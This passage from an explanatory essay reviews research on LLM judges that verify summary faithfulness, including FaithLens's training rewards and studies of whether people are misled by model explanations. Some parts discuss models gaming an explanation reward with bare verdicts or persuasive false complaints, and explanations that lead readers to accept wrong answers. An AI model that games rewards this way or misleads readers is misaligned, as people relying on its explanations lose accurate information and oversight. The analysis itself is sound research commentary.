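*Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tries to teach a small judge both the error types and the reasons. The researchers collected about 100,000 summaries written by ten models. For each sentence in a summary, Llama 3 70B wrote a reason and chose an error type or "no error". They then trained Llama 3 8B to reproduce these answers.

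The small model's balanced accuracy on sentences rose from 57.4% to 73.4%, close to its teacher's 77.3%. Training on a much smaller set of human verdicts gave 69.8%. Adding written reasons to the bare verdicts slightly lowered accuracy on sentences but improved the ranking of the models that had written the summaries. Accuracy on sentences recovered when the training data also included error types.

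Oh and colleagues then tested whether the model chose the right one of seven error types. Before training, it was right 14.3% of the time on average, the same as guessing. After training, it was right 27.8% of the time, with 52.5% for wrong entities and 0% for wrong references, which were rare in the training data. They call this "error localization", but knowing the error type doesn't establish where the error is. For example, "wrong entity" would fit both the wrong age in the Apollo summary and the invented complaint about Aldrin. They didn't score the model's reasons, though doing so would have distinguished the two errors.

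### How FaithLens learns to explain

Si and colleagues built FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter judge, in December 2025. Its training rewards the explanation itself. FaithLens takes a document and a claim, such as a summary sentence, and writes out its reasoning, then a short explanation for the user, then a verdict.

Training starts with 35,554 documents and claims from public datasets, which come with verdicts but no explanations. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the reasoning, an explanation and its own verdict for each. Three filters then remove about two thirds of the examples.

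1. **Label.** An example goes if DeepSeek's verdict differs from the dataset's label. This removes 14,258 examples, or 40%. DeepSeek does well on the test sets, so some of the removed examples may have had wrong labels.
2. **Explanation.** Llama 3.1 8B, the model to be trained, reads the document, the claim and the reasoning. The filter measures how strongly it expects the correct label, with and without the explanation. If the explanation doesn't make the correct label more likely, the example goes. This removes another 4,363.
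3. **Diversity.** The researchers group the remaining examples into ten clusters and take the most central one from each. An example stays only if showing it to the model makes the correct label more likely for at least five of these ten. This removes 5,004 and leaves 11,929.

The model first learns to imitate these examples. It then practises on 16,714 others through reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that earn a high reward. For each claim it writes seven answers, and the training favours those that score above the group's average. An answer can earn three points:

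```
reward = 1 if the verdict is right
       + 1 if a weaker model reaches the right verdict with the explanation's help
       + 1 if the answer has the required format
```

The weaker model, an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B, receives the document, the claim and the explanation. The idea is that an explanation clear enough to guide a weak model must contain the relevant evidence.

FaithLens's verdicts averaged 86.4 across 12 test sets, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 56.3 for Llama 3.1 8B before training. The 0.3 difference is too small to show that FaithLens is a better judge than GPT-5.2, but running it on 1,200 examples cost about $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. Only four of the 12 sets contain summaries. On those four, FaithLens averaged 84.1, GPT-5.2 averaged 81.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which generated FaithLens's training examples, averaged 84.6.

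GPT-4.1 gave FaithLens's explanations an average rating of 90.4 and GPT-5.2's 94.4. With GPT-5 mini as the rater, FaithLens stayed at 90.4 and GPT-5.2 got 92.0.

Si and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | Verdicts | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| No imitation stage | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| No filters | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| No label filter | 83.5 | 86.0 |
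| No explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| No diversity filter | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| No reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |

Rewarding correct verdicts improved the verdicts by about three points but the explanations by less than one. Adding a reward for explanations then improved the explanations by almost six points. At least by these ratings, training a judge only to give correct verdicts does little to improve its explanations.

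Another variant tests the order of reasoning and explanation. After the imitation stage alone, the model scored 82.6 on verdicts when it reasoned before explaining, and 75.8 when it had learned to begin with the explanation. A short explanation evidently can't replace the longer reasoning.

### Whether a wrong explanation could earn the reward

The explanation reward depends only on the weaker model's verdict. Suppose the claim is the faulty Apollo summary and the right verdict is "No". The explanations below are invented, and the last column assumes the weaker model's verdict follows from the explanation.

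| Explanation | Identifies a real error? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Armstrong was 38, not 39." | Yes | 1 |
| "Only Armstrong landed on the Moon." | No | 1 |
| "The document does not support this claim." | No | 1 |

The procedure doesn't prevent this, because the prompt tells the weaker model to use the explanation, and the training doesn't remove statements of the verdict before passing the explanation on. A bare statement of the right verdict would also make the correct label more likely, so the explanation filter has the same weakness.

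The runs with parts removed are some evidence that FaithLens learned to do more than state its verdict. Removing the explanation reward lowered the ratings by 5.7 points. It should have made little difference if the weaker model had simply copied the verdict from each explanation, because the explanation reward would then have duplicated the verdict reward. FaithLens's published explanations also cite specific evidence. But the reward could have taught it to be persuasive as well as informative, and a detailed, confident complaint about Aldrin might guide the weaker model better than a terse remark about Armstrong's age.

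An explanation can also earn the point without helping, because the weaker model sees the document and may work out the answer itself. When Si and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reader instead of the weaker model, the explanation rating dropped from 90.4 to 86.5. They suggest that a strong reader ignores bad explanations and answers correctly anyway. This is less common with a weak reader but can still happen.

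GPT-4.1's ratings can't establish whether the explanations are correct, because an explanation can get a high rating without matching a known error. The rating prompt also presents the verdict as correct, and its definition of informativeness favours detail the conclusion doesn't need. For a claim that dates a 2007 Tom and Jerry film to 1940, FaithLens identifies the wrong year and then confirms that the claim describes animation correctly, which Si and colleagues count as a strength. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues prepared the reference explanations for FINAL, they removed remarks about what a summary had got right because they considered them irrelevant.

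People also compared FaithLens with GPT-4o on 120 examples for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. They preferred FaithLens's explanation for informativeness in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12%. For readability, they preferred GPT-4o's in 23% of cases and FaithLens's in 15%. These preferences don't measure misattribution either. The evaluation could have checked for it directly, because two of the 12 test sets come from TofuEval, where human annotators explained what was wrong with each inconsistent sentence.

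Summaries with planted errors, like those in SummExecEdit, would also allow a stricter reward. The weaker model could receive the source, the faulty summary and the explanation, and have to identify the altered phrase. Merely stating that the summary is inconsistent would not help it, and the complaint about Aldrin would direct it to the wrong words.

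## How far a reader can rely on an explanation

How useful a judge's explanations are to a reader depends partly on how many of the summaries contain errors. Scores Thorat and colleagues report for Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, show how large this effect can be.

Opus flagged 67% of the inconsistent summaries in SummExecEdit and about 25% of the consistent ones. Given 100 of each, it would flag 92 summaries, and its explanations would receive about 49 points of credit, or roughly half a point per flag. But half the summaries in SummExecEdit are inconsistent by design, and the share among a publisher's summaries may be much lower. The second column shows what happens if only 100 of 1,000 summaries are inconsistent.

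| | 100 inconsistent, 100 consistent | 100 inconsistent, 900 consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent summaries flagged | 67 | 67 |
| Consistent summaries flagged | 25 | 225 |
| All flags | 92 | 292 |
| Explanation credit | 49 | 49 |
| Credit per flag | 53% | 17% |

Opus explains the real errors equally well in both columns. The share falls because there are nine times as many faithful summaries for it to flag wrongly. When errors are rare, a low false alarm rate raises the share more than better explanations do. Even if Opus explained all 67 real errors perfectly, its share would reach only 23%. Gemini 2.0 Flash finds fewer errors but flags only about 5% of faithful summaries, so its share in the second case would be 43%.

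The calculation assumes that a judge's detection and false alarm rates don't change with the mix of summaries, that natural errors are as hard to find as planted ones, and that explanations of false alarms are worth nothing. It also treats credit as a count, although some explanations earn only half a point. If the human grades for Opus are more accurate than the automatic ones, the 17% figure should be 21%.

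These figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't describe current models. A judge that found 95 of the 100 errors, explained 90 of them correctly and flagged 1% of the faithful summaries would score 87% in the second case.

### What a reader can check

A judge that raises many false alarms can still be useful to a reader who has the source open, because each explanation contains a specific claim that the reader can check. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* reports that 80 of GPT-4's 101 objections were at least partly correct. From this it calculates that at least 6% of AggreFact's labels were wrong, and it suggests that checkable explanations can make annotation faster and better. However, the annotator could see GPT-4's arguments while judging the summaries, and may have found some of them too persuasive.

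Peisakhovsky and colleagues used the same approach to add missing errors to FINAL, raising the number of known errors by 31%. People had already annotated the data, so asking more people seemed unlikely to uncover many of the remaining errors. Accepting GPT-4o's suggestions unchecked would have added many false ones.

Some suggestions were impossible to judge even with the source at hand. One summary reported that the astronaut Chris Hadfield had left the International Space Station, while the article had only "the time came for his departure". Another called an accident "serious" when the article mentioned that the injured needed hospital treatment. The researchers dropped such cases, but an editor would have to decide.

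Even careful checking of explanations can't catch the errors a model misses, because a "consistent" verdict comes with no claim to test. In the example with 1,000 summaries, Opus would pass 708, and 33 of them would contain an error. That is 4.7%, about half the original rate of 10%, but the reader can't tell from the verdicts which 33 they are. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* also concludes that people still need to check the summaries a model accepts.

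Confirming an explanation establishes only one error, and a summary can still contain an error after its explanation is refuted. For example, a reader could correctly dismiss the complaint about Aldrin and then wrongly approve the Apollo summary, which still contains an error. In the balanced case, if credit is again treated as a count, Opus gives 43 wrong explanations: 25 for faithful summaries and 18 for summaries with a real error that it failed to explain. So 42% of the summaries with a wrong explanation would still contain an error, compared with about 7% in the case with 1,000 summaries.

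### Whether people notice wrong explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested how far people can rely on ChatGPT's explanations. (This is a different team from the one that built FaithLens.) They asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each worker saw 20 claims with one kind of help. The table shows how often workers judged the claims correctly when ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict and when it reached the wrong one.

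| Help | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People checked a claim in about one minute with ChatGPT's explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse with its explanation than with no help. Those who rejected a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself, which a more capable model would do less often. People given both the explanation and the passages took as long as those given only the passages, and did not do significantly better.

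The table also allows a rough estimate of when explanations are the better help. If ChatGPT is right in a share q of cases, explanations beat passages when:

```
0.87q + 0.35(1 − q) > 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q)
                  q > 0.70
```

ChatGPT was right about 78% of the time, so its explanations and the passages helped people almost equally. Opus would be right in 73% of its flags in the balanced case, but in only 23% when one summary in ten is inconsistent. If people reacted to Opus's explanations as they did to ChatGPT's, passages would help them much more than explanations when inconsistent summaries are that rare.

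A newer study, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), used a task closer to checking a summary. In it, 162 people checked short answers, such as the main finding or the recommended actions, that a model had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had three passages selected by a search program, and a third had a model's explanation.

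The paper gives each group's average acceptance and accuracy, and these imply how many of the wrong answers each group caught:

```
share of wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6
```

| Help | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
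| Model's explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed, because people with explanations accepted nearly all the right answers as well as most of the wrong ones. Measuring only accuracy would therefore miss the problem. The harm occurred mostly with answers that listed or summarised several facts. For simple answers, such as a study's location, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy.

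The study's design probably exaggerates the effect. The model was prompted to justify every answer, including wrong ones, but participants were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. They also couldn't open the article. A judge that checks for errors would defend fewer wrong answers, and a reader with the article could catch some of its mistakes.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied which part of a model's output misleads people. Participants checked sentences from a chatbot's replies and could search the web as they did so. On the 280 sentences about which the assisting model was least confident, showing participants search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy improved where the model was right and did not measurably fall where it was wrong. When the researchers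 also showed the model's reasoning and verdicts, people did better where the model was right but worse where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall.

Evidence stopped helping the participants once they had more practice. By then, the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate than they were with no help.

Results from other tasks are similar, with some exceptions. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. In one condition, Claude Sonnet offered up to three answers with a short reason for each. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups of three people were right 36.7% of the time without its help and 20.6% with it. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

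Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their results don't clearly support this. Participants judged a model's answers to hard science problems that they couldn't solve themselves. An explanation in favour of the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong answers only from about 53% to 58%. With arguments on both sides, people accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones. Each condition had only 25 people, so the differences for wrong answers could be due to chance.

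Sun reports a fact-checking study in which explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. People often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations, and those who said they relied less on the model used the evidence more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a consistent finding from a study in which 77 people worked with a model that gave them plausible falsehoods, including while they summarised articles. Those who over-relied on it tended to skip reading the material first and to copy whole paragraphs.

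The studies suggest that explanations are most dangerous when the reader can't or doesn't look at the evidence. But they classify explanations as right or wrong by the model's verdict or answer, so they leave out the case that matters most here, a right verdict with a wrong reason. An explanation that correctly called the Apollo summary inconsistent but wrongly identified Aldrin as the error would count as right. A reader who believed it would also give the right verdict, and the experiment would count that as a success. To measure the harm, researchers would have to ask readers to correct the summary.

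### The gap between detecting and explaining

Saunders and colleagues had more encouraging results when they gave people model-written critiques of summaries. People had the source text and up to eight critiques, which they could use, edit or ignore. When writers had deliberately inserted flaws, people found them 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques.

The critiques did not make people noticeably less careful. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73% when they did not. People with help made more valid criticisms, 0.96 per summary instead of 0.62, but still missed more than half of the inserted flaws. Most of the models' critiques concerned missing content, which was a legitimate complaint in this task but isn't a faithfulness error.

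In the same paper, the researchers asked whether a model can explain every flaw it detects. They had a model write two summaries and chose the better one in two ways:

1. The model estimates how likely each summary is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the one with the lower estimate.
2. The model writes a critique of each summary. A person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the summary with the less serious flaw.

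The critiques led to worse summaries than the estimates did, which suggests that the model could not put everything it detected into words. The gap was about the same for the small and large models tested, so greater capability alone did not close it. But critiques did better than estimates for adding numbers and for questions about a text.

Saunders and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they don't express. They also mention that a model might instead recognise a style of writing that often comes with flaws, without having found any particular flaw. It would then have nothing to explain, even though its estimate was useful.

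The results from SummExecEdit suggest that a judge can detect an error without being able to explain it, or the reverse. When Opus flagged an error but explained it wrongly, it may have detected something it couldn't explain, unless the flag was just lucky. Other judges could explain errors they had missed once the prompt stated that there was one.

A better critic also doesn't necessarily make a better team of person and model. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, a critique-writing model that OpenAI presented in 2024, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the model alone.

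### Checking an explanation against the source

These results support using an explanation to locate a possible error in the summary, then checking the source to decide whether it is one. A reader can do this in four steps.

1. **Find the blamed words in the summary.** If the explanation doesn't identify any, it is either vague or about an omission.
2. **Find what the source has on the same point.** Search the whole source, because the judge may have quoted the wrong passage or overlooked a second one.
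3. **Compare the two.** The source may contradict the words, contain nothing that supports them, or state or imply them. Only in the first two cases is there an error.
4. **Rule out mere omission.** If the complaint is that something is missing, ask whether its absence makes a statement in the summary untrue.

The table applies the steps to some invented explanations of the Apollo summary. The one about Michael Collins is for a version of the summary that also mentions that he stayed in orbit.

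| Explanation | Blamed words | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only Armstrong landed on the Moon." | Both men landed | "They landed on the Moon four days later" | Supported, so reject the complaint |
| "Armstrong was 41, not 39." | "Both 39" | "Neil Armstrong, 38" | A real error, but the right age is 38 |
| "The landing was not on July 16." | The landing date | Launch on July 16, landing four days later | Contradicted, so change the date to July 20 |
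| "The source does not mention Collins." | Collins in orbit | Nothing | True but unsupported, so remove it |
| "The summary fails to mention that Armstrong was first." | None | Armstrong was the first man on the Moon | An omission that makes nothing untrue, so reject the complaint |

As the explanation about Armstrong's age shows, the correction should come from the source and not from the judge.

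Claims that something is missing from the source take the most work to confirm. A single sentence can be enough to prove a contradiction, but to confirm that the source never mentions Collins, the reader has to search all of it and look for indirect references such as "the third astronaut". A word search helps in a long document, but it won't find a fact that follows from two separate passages.

Reading the summary and the source before the explanation probably also helps. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on a model's advice if they had to make an initial decision first. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on explanations of summary errors. The procedure also takes longer than reading only the explanation, so a publisher that adopts it saves less time by using the judge.

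### What a wrong explanation costs

How much of this effort is worthwhile depends on what happens after the judge gives its explanation.

In annotation, a wrong explanation mostly wastes a person's time, so it makes sense to have the judge list every possible error, as Peisakhovsky and colleagues did, and let people discard the false ones. In the example with 1,000 summaries, annotators would review only the 292 flagged ones. They could find up to 67 of the 100 inconsistent summaries by reading each flagged summary in full, but only about 49 by checking just the errors the judge listed. Checking a random sample of the unflagged summaries would show how many errors the judge had missed.

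Wrong explanations are much riskier when corrections are automatic, because nobody checks the complaint before the text changes. At 17% credit per flag, most of the changes would alter sound text, and a correction like the one that removed Aldrin from the landing would reach readers. I would let a program apply a correction only if it can quote the blamed words and a source passage that contradicts them, and if a separate check confirms the contradiction. Complaints without such a passage, including those about unsupported additions, should go to a person.

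An audit usually concerns the whole collection, for instance how many of a system's summaries are inconsistent. Here a wrong explanation does no harm if the verdict is right, but counting flags gives a badly inflated answer. Opus would flag 29.2% of the 1,000 summaries when only 10% are inconsistent. An auditor who knows the judge's detection and false alarm rates can correct for this:

```
true rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)
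          = (0.292 − 0.25) / (0.67 − 0.25)
          = 0.10
```

Both rates have to come from summaries of the same kind, labelled by people who haven't seen the judge's output. When a judge raises so many false alarms, a small error in its false alarm rate can also change the corrected estimate a lot. If the real rate were 27% instead of 25%, the estimate would fall from 10% to about 5.5%. An audit of how the judge reaches its verdicts also needs experiments that change the input.

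Wrong explanations can do the most lasting damage when used in training, because a model rewarded for convincing explanations may learn to produce persuasive false complaints. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good summary may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. Collecting more ratings wouldn't solve this, because raters who find the same false complaint convincing will all reward it. Rewarding the model for locating planted errors is safer.
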